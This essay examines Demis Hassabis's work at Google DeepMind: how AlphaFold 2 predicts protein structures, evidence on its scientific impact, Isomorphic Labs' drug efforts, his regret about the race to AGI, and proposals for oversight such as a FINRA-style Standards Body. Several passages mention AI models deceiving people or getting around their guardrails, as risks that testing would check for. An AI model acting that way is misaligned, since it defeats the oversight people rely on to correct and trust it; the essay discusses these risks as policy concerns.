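# Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind on Scientific AI Such as AlphaFold and the Race to AGI

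## AlphaFold, AGI and DeepMind's two aims

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Google DeepMind, the division that leads Google's work on AI. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. He also leads Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that builds on AlphaFold and is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind also develops Gemini, a family of general-purpose models that converse, write software and work with images and video.

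Hassabis, who runs one of the companies racing to build general AI, has said that he would have liked a slower approach to it and more tools like AlphaFold. Whether that view is consistent with his role depends partly on what AlphaFold is and partly on what he and his co-founders set up DeepMind to do.

### Narrow AI and AGI

A narrow AI is built for one kind of task and cannot do others. Hassabis's usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In a lecture at Oxford, Hassabis (2016) pointed out that Deep Blue could not even play noughts and crosses unless its engineers reprogrammed it from scratch. Grandmasters and programmers had worked out rules for playing good chess, and the machine applied them at enormous speed. Hassabis told the interviewer Cleo Abram in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO* that the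 intelligence was in the people.

AlphaFold differs from Deep Blue in that it learned the rules of protein folding from examples instead of having people write them down. It is still narrow, and Hassabis uses it as his example of narrow AI in the same interview. It predicts a structure from a sequence of amino acids and has no other use. A system that learns can still be narrow, because narrowness depends on the range of things it can do.

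Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at the other end of that range. In the 2016 lecture, Hassabis described it fairly loosely, as one set of algorithms that works "out of the box" across many environments and tasks. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with his Google colleague James Manyika, he now defines it more strictly, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, because the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. He suggests testing for it by training a system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. At Davos in January 2026, he told Alex Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* that AGI in this sense was five to ten years away.

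A frontier model, such as Gemini, is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Hassabis does not count such models as AGI, but he told Kantrowitz he was sure they would be a key component of it, perhaps along with one or two further breakthroughs.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and almost all organisms build their chains from the same twenty. The chain folds in milliseconds or less, and its final shape largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence is cheap. Finding the shape by experiment, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). The part of the protein folding problem that matters here is whether the shape can be computed from the sequence alone. Trying every possible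 shape is hopeless, since an average protein has something like $10^{300}$ of them.

DeepMind's first AlphaFold beat its competitors in 2018 but was not accurate enough for experimenters to rely on. The team started again with a new design, AlphaFold 2. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the design in detail.

The program starts with the protein's sequence, searches genetic databases for related sequences from other organisms, and aligns them in rows. If experimenters have already solved the shape of a related protein, it can use that too. Evolution leaves traces of the protein's shape in the alignment. Suppose the 20th and 85th amino acids touch in the folded protein. A mutation at position 20 that spoils the contact will often survive only alongside a compensating mutation at position 85, so those two columns tend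 to change together across many species. This hints that the two positions are close in space, however far apart they are on the chain.

The neural network keeps two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. A stack of 48 processing blocks revises each table in the light of the other. Any set of distances that describes a real object has to satisfy the triangle inequality,

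$$d_{ik} \le d_{ij} + d_{jk},$$

and for that reason the designers had the network update the pair table in triangles: what it holds about positions $i$ and $k$ changes with what it holds about $i$ and $j$ and about $j$ and $k$.

A second part of the network turns the tables into a structure. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and shifts and rotates them into place over several rounds. The result then goes back through the whole network for further passes. The final output gives a position for every atom except the hydrogens, plus a confidence score for each amino acid, so a biologist can see which parts of the prediction to trust.

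AlphaFold learned all this from roughly 150,000 structures that structural biologists had worked out over several decades. In training, the network predicted a structure, and the training procedure compared the predicted atoms with the real ones and adjusted the network to reduce the error. The team also hid parts of the aligned sequences and had the network fill them in. Because 150,000 examples is not many for machine learning, the team added to them. They ran a first trained network on about 350,000 further sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on three quarters predictions and one quarter experimental structures. The main training run took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips.

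The test was CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest that structural biologists have held every two years since 1994. It is a blind test: the entrants get sequences whose structures experimenters have only just solved and not yet made public. The headline measure is the typical distance between where the prediction puts the backbone atoms and where they really are,

$$\text{r.m.s.d.} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i - y_i\rVert^2},$$

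taken after laying one structure over the other and dropping the worst-fitting 5% of positions. AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so the typical error was smaller than an atom. With side chains included, the figures were 1.5 and 3.5. On a later and larger set of 3,144 protein chains with no close relative in the training data, the median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms, somewhat worse but in the same region. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, who had served on the contest's assessment team, called the result astonishing.

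AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops sharply when the databases hold fewer than about 30 related sequences, and also for proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins. It also predicts static structures, although proteins move. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind built with Isomorphic Labs, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs.

### What scientists have done with it

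Research groups in the field usually set up a server where biologists could submit a sequence and get a prediction some days later. Hassabis told Abram that in a 2021 meeting he instead worked out on his phone how long it would take to fold every protein known to science. There were about 200 million, and AlphaFold could fold one in around ten seconds, so the job would take one machine some 63 years, or 63 machines one year, which is little computing for Google. DeepMind therefore folded them all. It opened a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute in 2021, and a year later the database held more than 200 million predicted structures.

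*Using AI to accelerate scientific discovery* (Hassabis, 2023), a set of slides for the US president's science advisers, reports over one million users of the AlphaFold database. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports over three million researchers in more than 190 countries by November 2025. Both figures are DeepMind's own cumulative counts, so they show the database's reach but little about how much any one researcher benefited from it.

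The nuclear pore complex, which Hassabis names as his favourite example, gives a better idea of that. It is the ring-shaped gateway through which molecules enter and leave the cell nucleus, and a human one contains about 1,000 proteins of some 30 kinds. The best earlier models covered 46% of its core, according to EMBL, the European molecular biology laboratory that took part in the work. Mosalaganti, Obarska-Kosinska and colleagues (2022) raised this to more than 90% in *AI-based structure prediction empowers integrative structural analysis of human nuclear pores*. They needed both electron microscopy, which gave them the outline of the whole pore inside cells, and AlphaFold 2, which gave them the shapes of pieces that nobody had solved. They then fitted the pieces into the outline.

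Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared the output of researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with that of matched structural biologists who did not. The AlphaFold group submitted experimentally solved structures at a 45 to 49% higher rate, but published only 2.5% more papers (5.1% for whole laboratories). The Innovation Growth Lab, which carried out the study, acknowledges financial support from Google DeepMind.

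Hill and Stein got a different result when they counted every experimental structure added to the public Protein Data Bank: the rate has barely changed since 2021. If AlphaFold had made its users nearly 50% more productive, and its users were a large part of the field, the total should have risen unless everyone else slowed down. A more likely explanation for at least some of the gap is that busy laboratories adopted the tool first. Hill and Stein cite separate work that found this pattern among structural biologists. Matching researchers on their past careers can reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

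Hill and Stein's most informative comparison is between proteins that already had an experimental structure in 2021 and proteins that did not. The solved proteins gained little from AlphaFold, while the unsolved ones gained a usable model. Hill and Stein therefore took the change in research on the unsolved proteins and subtracted the change on the solved ones. Basic research on the unsolved group rose by 15 to 40% relative to the other. The NBER's summary, *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, reports that for proteins with no solved structural neighbour, the share of experiments that used an existing model as a starting template rose by 21 percentage points.

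There is less evidence that AlphaFold has helped drug development. Hassabis said in early 2023, in Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, that he liked to think it had sped up drug development by a few years. Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug testing on the newly modelled proteins in the first three years. Their data are noisy and leave out what pharmaceutical companies keep private, so they could have missed an effect, but nobody has yet measured one. The best-supported claim for AlphaFold is that it has opened up neglected proteins to basic research.

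### The plan of 2010

DeepMind's founders had a broader aim than building tools for biologists. In the Oxford lecture, Hassabis described a mission with two steps, first to solve intelligence and then to use it to solve everything else. He compared the company, which then had about 200 researchers and engineers, to the Apollo programme. The second step follows if the first fully succeeds, because a system that can learn anything can learn science too.

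DeepMind began with games. A game provides a score, so progress is easy to measure, and a computer can play as many rounds as the researchers like. One early system learned dozens of Atari games using the same settings, receiving only the pixels on the screen and the score. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Hassabis told Scientific American that work on AlphaFold began roughly the day after the team got back from that match in Seoul.

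Hassabis has consistently described DeepMind's scientific work as part of its pursuit of AGI. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), he said that the founders wanted DeepMind to be the first company to build AGI and that science was the main thing they wanted to apply it to. He also said that goals as ambitious as building AGI or solving all disease require intermediate goals, and gave AlphaGo, AlphaFold and now Gemini as examples. By his account, AlphaFold was a step in an AGI project from the day it started, and DeepMind never chose to build scientific tools instead of AGI.

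AlphaFold 2 is a quite specialised piece of engineering, not a general algorithm applied to biology. It has 32 component algorithms, its designers built facts about molecular geometry into it, and DeepMind brought in biologists, chemists and biophysicists to get it working. AlphaFold belongs to the AGI project because of its purpose and the experience of the people who made it.

### From research laboratory to Google's main AI developer

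Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for £400 million, according to The Times Magazine. Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg's Facebook and told Fortune that he chose Google mostly for its computing power, which he expected to bring AGI closer. The terms protected both of his aims. He told Nilay Patel (2023), in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, that DeepMind had agreed with Google to pursue research into general AI and use AI to speed up scientific discovery. Google's other AI group, Google Brain, worked more closely with Google's products.

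This arrangement lasted until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. DeepMind already had its own language models, but Hassabis said shortly afterwards that it had held them back in part because it was still checking how they could go wrong. He told Patel that the leading laboratories' models were about equally capable at the time, and that they were all surprised by how much the public wanted one. Google went into what Abram calls "code red", and in 2023 Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain under Hassabis.

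Hassabis has given different accounts of how directly the one led to the other. In 2023 he told Patel that the link was indirect and that AI had matured enough to go into products. When Abram gave him a blunter version in 2026 that included the code red, he said it had felt that way from the inside too. He told Fortune a more practical reason, which was that even Google did not have enough computing power for two frontier projects, so the two groups had to pool what they had and build one model, Gemini.

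Google DeepMind now supplies the models behind Search, YouTube, Chrome and the Gemini app, and Hassabis calls it Google's engine room. Its release of Gemini 3 in late 2025 led OpenAI to declare a code red, as Google had done earlier. By December 2026, the current generation was Gemini 4, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were the three developers of the strongest publicly available models.

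## Why Hassabis says AI should have stayed longer in the lab

In August 2025, Hassabis said that AI should have stayed longer in the lab. He had made parts of the argument earlier, and he gave the fullest version in April 2026. Over that time, he changed what he wanted to delay.

### From careful release to slower AGI

In January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT came out, Hassabis warned in Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023) against "moving fast and breaking things", an old Facebook motto, and urged his competitors to take more care. He said some AI developers were like experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. Time took this as a call for the race to slow down. But DeepMind had only a short delay in mind for its own chatbot, Sparrow. It was considering a private test version for later in 2023, and first wanted to add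 features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources.

On a New York Times podcast that July, *A.I. Could Solve Some of Humanity's Hardest Problems. It Already Has*, Klein (2023) asked what would happen if developers stopped building systems that mimic people and built systems for problems such as clean energy and drug discovery. Hassabis answered that a general system was still DeepMind's final goal, but that nobody had to wait for AGI to benefit from specialised AI. He was describing specialised tools as an early benefit of the AGI project, not yet arguing that the project should slow down.

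Hassabis told The Guardian in an interview that, if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". Crouse (2025) reported this in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*, along with Hassabis's remark that hallucination, or confident but false output, was one reason laboratories had held back their own ChatGPT-like systems.

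In April 2026, Abram read the remark back to Hassabis and asked what the change of course had gained and lost. Hassabis said he would have liked the best scientists to work together on the last stages of building AGI, making sure they understood each step before taking the next. He compared this to CERN, the particle physics laboratory that many countries run jointly. He thought this approach might have taken a decade longer, or even two, and that researchers would have built many more systems like AlphaFold in the meantime.

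"Staying in the lab" therefore covers both holding back existing models and putting off building more capable ones. A company could do either without the other, by building quickly in secret or by building slowly and publishing everything. The 2023 warning was mainly about the handling and release of existing technology, the 2026 answer is about building, and the Guardian remark fits both.

### The argument in four premises

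Hassabis has never set the argument out formally, but it comes down to something like this:

1. AGI matters so much that ten or twenty more years of careful work would be a fair price for getting it right.
2. Slower work, shared among the best scientists, would bring a better understanding of each step.
3. Narrow tools could deliver cures, new materials and new energy sources while the world waited.
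4. This path was really open.

The first three would make the slow path better than the one the industry took. Without the fourth, the argument describes an ideal but does not show that anyone made the wrong choice.

### Whether AGI is worth the wait

Hassabis told Abram that AGI may be the most transformative technology in human history. His two main fears are that people or states will use it for harm and that AI systems will go wrong as they begin to carry out whole tasks on their own. He thought the second could become a serious problem within two to four years. He said that building guardrails such systems cannot get around is an "incredibly hard technical challenge".

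In the same interview he said that AGI could help to cure terrible diseases and make energy almost free within fifty years. If so, a delay has a price too, because people will die of diseases that an earlier AGI would have cured. A rough way to write the trade-off is that waiting is worth it if

$$\Delta p \cdot V > (1-s)\,B\,T,$$

where $T$ is the length of the delay in years, $B$ is the good that AGI would do per year, and $s$ is the share of that good which narrow tools could supply in the meantime. On the other side, $V$ is the value that a catastrophe would destroy, and $\Delta p$ is the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of one.

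For someone who thinks the survival of humanity is at stake, $V$ is enormous, and even a small $\Delta p$ justifies a long wait. But if the extra years do nothing for safety, $\Delta p$ is zero and the argument fails, however important AGI is. Hassabis gives no number for $\Delta p$. The first premise is plausible, but it depends heavily on the second, which is about $\Delta p$, and the third, which is about $s$.

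The delay also looks larger compared with the time he forecasts is left before AGI. In May 2026 he said that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner and that society had only a few years to prepare, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). If AGI would arrive in 2030 on the present course, the slower path would have delayed it until sometime between 2040 and 2050.

### Whether slower, shared work brings understanding

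Hassabis's argument for keeping AI in the lab longer is mostly about competition. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it from becoming unsafe. In a talk reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he called the present environment the most ferocious in history and worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories. A company that spends an extra six months studying its model falls six months behind any rival that does not. A single shared project would remove this incentive to skip the study.

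The best objection to keeping AI in the lab longer comes from Hassabis himself, who told Abram that even with good in-house testing, developers can't fully understand their systems until millions of people have stress-tested them. The surprise over ChatGPT partly supports this. By his account, developers were so aware of the flaws that they missed how people could use it. Experts working in private can presumably misjudge how a model will fail as well.

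AlphaFold had much less of this problem, if any, because DeepMind could measure its errors against known structures without releasing anything. Hassabis told Klein that language is more subjective and a computer can't simply check an answer against the truth, so developers have to rely on human feedback, which is noisy and slow to collect. The scientific method he admires in AlphaFold is therefore harder to apply to a general model, even with plenty of time.

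Still, public testing finds some kinds of failure better than others. Millions of users will quickly discover that a chatbot invents court cases. But if users are the ones who discover that a model can help someone make a weapon or get past its own guardrails, the harm may already be done. Those two dangers worry Hassabis most, and slow, careful lab testing looks clearly better than a public launch for finding them, though probably not for finding ordinary flaws.

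### Whether narrow tools could have delivered the cures

Hassabis's "maybe cured cancer" was a loose remark, and it would be unfair to treat it as a forecast. But he has been directly testing the idea behind it since he founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021.

At Davos in January 2025, Hassabis said he hoped to have "some AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind's Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year*. He called this the plan and said the company was working to cut drug discovery from a decade or more to weeks or months. No trial had begun by the end of 2025, and at Davos in January 2026 he moved the target to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). A competitor, Insilico, already had candidates in trials in China, Fortune (2026) reported that month.

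Hassabis later said that he had misspoken in 2025 and had meant preclinical trials, which test a drug in cells and animals before people take it. Quartz (2026) reports that the company had begun those trials. His correction leaves the end of 2026 as the company's only firm date for testing a drug in people.

In April 2026 he told Abram that Isomorphic had 18 or 19 drug programmes, in areas including heart disease, cancer and immunology. The company raised $2.1 billion in May and $5 billion in November, which Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, called the two largest cash infusions in biotech that year. In the November announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology, and Hassabis spoke of driving the first programmes "towards clinical trials". MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug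 design as first trials approach* (2026) noted that the announcement did not name the first candidate, include the data or give a date for the first human dose. A few days after the announcement, the company added a cancer partnership with the drug maker MSD. Robinson's *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (2026) describes it as combining MSD's own data with Isomorphic's design software. As of December 2026, Isomorphic had still not announced a human trial.

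Drug development is still slow, even though AlphaFold can predict a structure in seconds. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist and longtime writer on the drug industry, has argued since AlphaFold 2 appeared that missing protein structures were seldom what held it up. Most candidates fail later, in people, because the protein they target turns out not to drive the disease or because the drug causes unforeseen harm. Knowing the protein's structure more accurately does little to prevent either problem.

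The usual success rates fit this criticism. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, using figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the share of drugs that pass each stage:

| Stage | Main question | Usual length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
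| Phase 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | About 25 to 30% |

Multiplying the shares gives 6 to 7%, and Hassabis's own figure for drugs that get through all the clinical stages is about 10%. If all of Isomorphic's 18 or 19 programmes reached human trials and then succeeded at the usual rate, they would yield one or two medicines. The trials would take between two and seven years, however quickly a computer had designed the molecules. Isomorphic is betting that its drugs will beat the usual odds, but there are no results from patients yet to test this. The rest of the field offers little evidence either, because as of October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

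Hassabis accepts much of Lowe's point. He told both Klein and Abram that knowing a protein's structure is only one small part of drug discovery, but he says Isomorphic is building tools for the other parts. He told Abram that one system proposes a compound and predicts how strongly it will bind to the target protein. The software then checks the compound against the roughly 20,000 other proteins in the human body, because binding to the wrong one can cause side effects. It modifies the compound and repeats the process, and only the final candidates go to a laboratory for testing. Chemists could search thousands of times more compounds this way than at the bench.

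Some of these tools exist. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs described a design engine called IsoDDE. On the test cases least like its training data, IsoDDE placed a small molecule correctly on its protein about half the time, against about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. It can also estimate how tightly the molecule binds and find "cryptic" pockets, binding sites that stay hidden when the protein is on its own.

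This answers only part of the objection. IsoDDE should help chemists make a molecule that binds to its target and nothing else, which ought to reduce failures from side effects. But even a perfect molecule won't help the patient if the target was the wrong one. A better understanding of how proteins move and bind might eventually improve Phase 2 results as well. The blogger Dubach calls this "plausible but unproven", which seems about right. Choosing better targets takes a different sort of tool. DeepMind's AlphaGenome, which predicts whether a change to a single letter of DNA is harmful, is a step towards one, though Hassabis told Abram it was probably not yet good enough to reliably identify the mutations behind a patient's disease.

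So the record is evidence against quick cures, but not against the premise as Hassabis stated it in 2026. Ten or twenty years is long enough for several rounds of clinical trials, and Isomorphic is only five years old. The record gives more reason to doubt that the race to AGI is why the cures haven't arrived. Isomorphic has billions of dollars, Alphabet's backing and a Nobel laureate in charge. Its progress is limited by biology and clinical trials, which would have been just as slow if ChatGPT had never come out.

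### Whether the slower path was open

Hassabis told Abram that his plan was the ideal as it might have looked twenty or thirty years ago, when he was starting out, and that things went differently because technology is unpredictable. Progress in language surprised him. He and his colleagues had expected to need one, two or three more breakthroughs before a machine could handle concepts and abstractions, but transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers invented, were enough when combined with some reinforcement learning (training by reward).

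Several laboratories had such systems by 2022, and one release was enough to end the wait. Suppose five laboratories each have a one in ten chance of releasing their system in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold back for ten years is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. If each laboratory's chance of release is one in fifty per year, the chance that all five hold back is still only 36%. These numbers are invented, but with several laboratories, any realistic numbers will make a voluntary ten-year wait look unlikely to last.

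DeepMind had already reasoned similarly about its own work. In early 2022 it published Chinchilla, which showed that developers had trained many of the best models inefficiently and could get more capability from the same computing power. Hassabis told Time that DeepMind's ethics board had discussed whether publishing would be wrong, since less scrupulous firms could use the result. One reason it went ahead was that "we weren't the only people to know". That is a fair reason to publish a single paper, but if every laboratory applies it to every step, none of them will slow down.

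The chance to develop AGI slowly in the lab may have ended well before ChatGPT. Two of DeepMind's early investors, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, helped to fund OpenAI in 2015, and from then on a second well-financed group was aiming at AGI. Before that, a shared international project would have had few rivals to bring in, but its backers would have had to persuade governments to pay for a technology that most experts thought was far away. By the time language models made the technology seem worth funding, the companies were already competing, and only an agreement that bound all of them could have kept development slow.

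DeepMind could have fulfilled part of this wish without a treaty, however, by doing "more things like AlphaFold". It could have put more of its people and computers into narrow tools and left the frontier to others. But it would have given up its place in the race to AGI, which its founders had wanted to win from the start. Hassabis answers that he did not have to give up the tools, because he is still building them alongside Gemini. That is true, but it means the part of his plan that failed was the slow approach to AGI.

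### What the faster course has given

When asked, Hassabis told Abram that AI leaving the lab sooner had several benefits. Progress is faster, which helps all the good uses of AI. The public can use technology only three to six months behind what the laboratories have, and so gets a feel for what AI can and can't do. Society can adjust in steps, when it might otherwise have had no AGI one day and AGI the next. Millions of users also test the technology.

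Most of these are benefits of early release. They are good reasons to release finished models, and they weaken the regret Hassabis expressed to The Guardian, insofar as it was about chatbots. They are much weaker arguments against building AGI slowly. A shared project that took twenty years longer could still have released each model once its scientists understood it, and the public would have had more time to get used to each one. Of the benefits he listed, only faster progress depends on speed, and he attributes that speed to a "ferocious commercial pressure race" and to rivalry between the United States and China.

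Early release also set off the commercial race, so competing companies may not be able to have the public testing without the hurry. For anyone who thinks competition was unavoidable, the benefits of early release therefore count for more, because the race would have happened anyway.

The benefits seem to soften Hassabis's regret without outweighing it. He told Abram that there were positives and negatives, that things had not happened the way he had dreamed of years ago, and that as a "pragmatic engineer" he had to deal with the world as he found it. His regret is not very deep, though. Two months later, at Stanford, he said that the "broad arcs" of DeepMind's original plan had gone "unbelievably well".

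## Hassabis's proposals for coordination and DeepMind's part in the race

Since 2023 Hassabis has proposed several ways for companies and countries to coordinate on AI. He usually compares them to existing institutions. The proposals would affect the race in very different ways, but most would leave the companies competing to build AGI, with better information or stricter rules.

### The institutions he has borrowed from

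In October 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit, Hassabis told The Guardian that the world should start with something like the IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate research for governments. He hoped this would eventually lead to a CERN for AI safety research, and perhaps one day to an equivalent of the IAEA, the agency that inspects nuclear sites. In 2026 he added another model, FINRA, the private body that regulates stockbrokers in the United States.

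| Model | What an AI version would do | Would companies still race to AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Give governments an agreed account of what AI can do and how it could go wrong | Yes |
| CERN for safety | Pay for shared research on making AI safe | Yes |
| CERN for AGI | Build AGI itself in one shared project | No, if nobody stayed outside |
| IAEA | Inspect developers and their computing centres | Yes, within whatever limits the inspectors enforced |
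| FINRA | Test frontier models before release | Yes |

Hassabis has used the name CERN for two different plans. The 2023 plan was for safety research and would have let Google and its rivals keep racing while using the results. The joint AGI project he described to Abram in April 2026 would require the companies to hand over their most valuable work.

A CERN for AGI would also need a body like the IAEA to oversee projects outside it, because otherwise the shared project would be one more competitor in the race. CERN itself never had this problem, since no company was competing to find the Higgs boson for profit.

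### The pause letter and the chip argument

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter about AI. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed it. Hassabis refused, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

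Hassabis explained why to Sebastian Mallaby, whose biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*, came out in 2026. He said that a pause needs the whole world, including China, but only the signers would have stopped, and nobody would have monitored it. He thought it might even have made things worse, because chips and data centres would have kept improving. After a ten-year moratorium, he imagined, a programmer in a garage would own a computer as powerful as a data centre. The race would then restart with many new entrants, whereas in 2023 there were only a few leading developers, who all knew each other.

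The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories would not agree. Hassabis's points about non-signers and monitoring are therefore reasons to think that nobody would have granted the request, and he was probably right. The chip argument is more interesting because it applies even to a pause that everyone observes.

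How much it matters depends on the length of the pause. If the price of computation halves every $h$ years, a training run that costs $C$ today will cost

$$C(T) = C \cdot 2^{-T/h}$$

after a pause of $T$ years. Suppose that $h$ is two and a half years and the run costs $100 million today. After ten years the same run would cost about $6 million, which thousands of companies could afford. After six months it would still cost $87 million, and hardly anyone new could join. The letter asked for a minimum of six months, so Hassabis's example works against a pause twenty times as long.

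He also doubted that a pause would improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous models. But Amodei thinks current models are well worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the case against a pause is weaker now than when Hassabis made it.

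### A pause that everyone joins

Two months after the pause letter, Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told Mallaby that he had thought hard about it and would have liked another sentence on AI's potential benefits. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all. Signing was consistent with his refusal to sign the pause letter, because the statement did not commit its signers to any particular action.

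At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. He said "I think so" and then described his CERN idea, though his own forecasts for AGI would leave little time to arrange a pause.

A pause that everyone joined, with good inspections, would solve the problems of non-signers and monitoring, but chips would still improve. On the same assumptions as before, the $100 million run would cost $25 million after a five-year pause. This is an argument against the pause Hassabis says he would probably support, unless the pause is short or governments keep control of large-scale computing after it ends.

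This objection applies even more strongly to the slower path he wishes the field had taken, which might have added ten or twenty years. Over twenty years, the cost of the run would fall to about $400,000, so the shared project would have to stop outsiders from building AGI long after many of them could pay for the computers. One advantage over a pause is that the project's scientists would keep working. They would use better chips as they arrived and learn about safety, which would avoid a sudden jump in capability at the end of a moratorium. The project would still depend on inspectors, whose job would get harder every year.

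Meanwhile, the number of capable developers has kept growing. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equals the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). That month, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis warned that dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities could be in open-source models within 18 months, beyond any government's control. If coordination is easiest while there are few leading developers, his argument against the 2023 letter was also a reason to seek a better agreement quickly.

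### The Standards Body

In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". He had already spent months discussing a more regular system with the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories.

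In July, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes a US Standards Body modelled on FINRA, with government oversight and funding mostly from industry. The body would choose benchmarks and regularly update them. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether it was open or closed. Models below the thresholds, for instance from startups or universities, would be exempt.

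Frontier developers would share each new model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its guardrails. At first it would write these tests with the companies. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass. The scheme would be voluntary until the tests had proved effective. After that, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US market.

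All of this happens at release, so a company could still train models as fast as it liked and use them internally, including to build their successors. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a company that handed over its model two days before launch would still comply with the rule as Hassabis wrote it.

Only one clause could affect the race itself. It would let the body tighten the rules if the danger became serious enough, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". The essay does not specify who would decide that the danger was serious enough, what evidence they would need, or what would happen to a company that refused. Those are the hard questions about any pause, and Hassabis had raised some of them in 2023.

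### Support and criticism

The proposal was popular with the industry. Kahn lists endorsements from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who generally opposes tech regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering such a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which also oversees FINRA.

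Much of the criticism was about who would pay. FINRA depends on money from the firms it polices, and its record, as Kahn describes it, makes it a worrying model. A former head of enforcement said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although a consultancy that works with securities lawyers found at least 13 that it thought qualified.

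Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. That would reduce the companies' influence over decisions, but they would still provide most of the money. This dependence could also be a bigger problem than at FINRA, which has thousands of member firms and can risk offending any one of them. An AI body would rely on a handful of developers for most of its budget and, at first, for much of its expertise.

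Bengio accepted that a voluntary start was pragmatic but wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making the rules mandatory. Hassabis's essay sets a condition for that change but no date. Kahn also points out that even mandatory rules would leave a gap, because a government that built a model for its own military would not care about access to the US market, and its model could still be catastrophic.

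Amodei had already proposed stricter oversight in June 2026, when he published an essay on AI policy and a legislative proposal for testing frontier models. He wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. According to Axios, the main difference between the two plans was who would hold the authority. Amodei also wanted binding rules from Washington, while Hassabis would let the companies volunteer first. Hassabis's plan was easier for an administration that disliked licensing to accept, and it would also be easier for the companies to accept.

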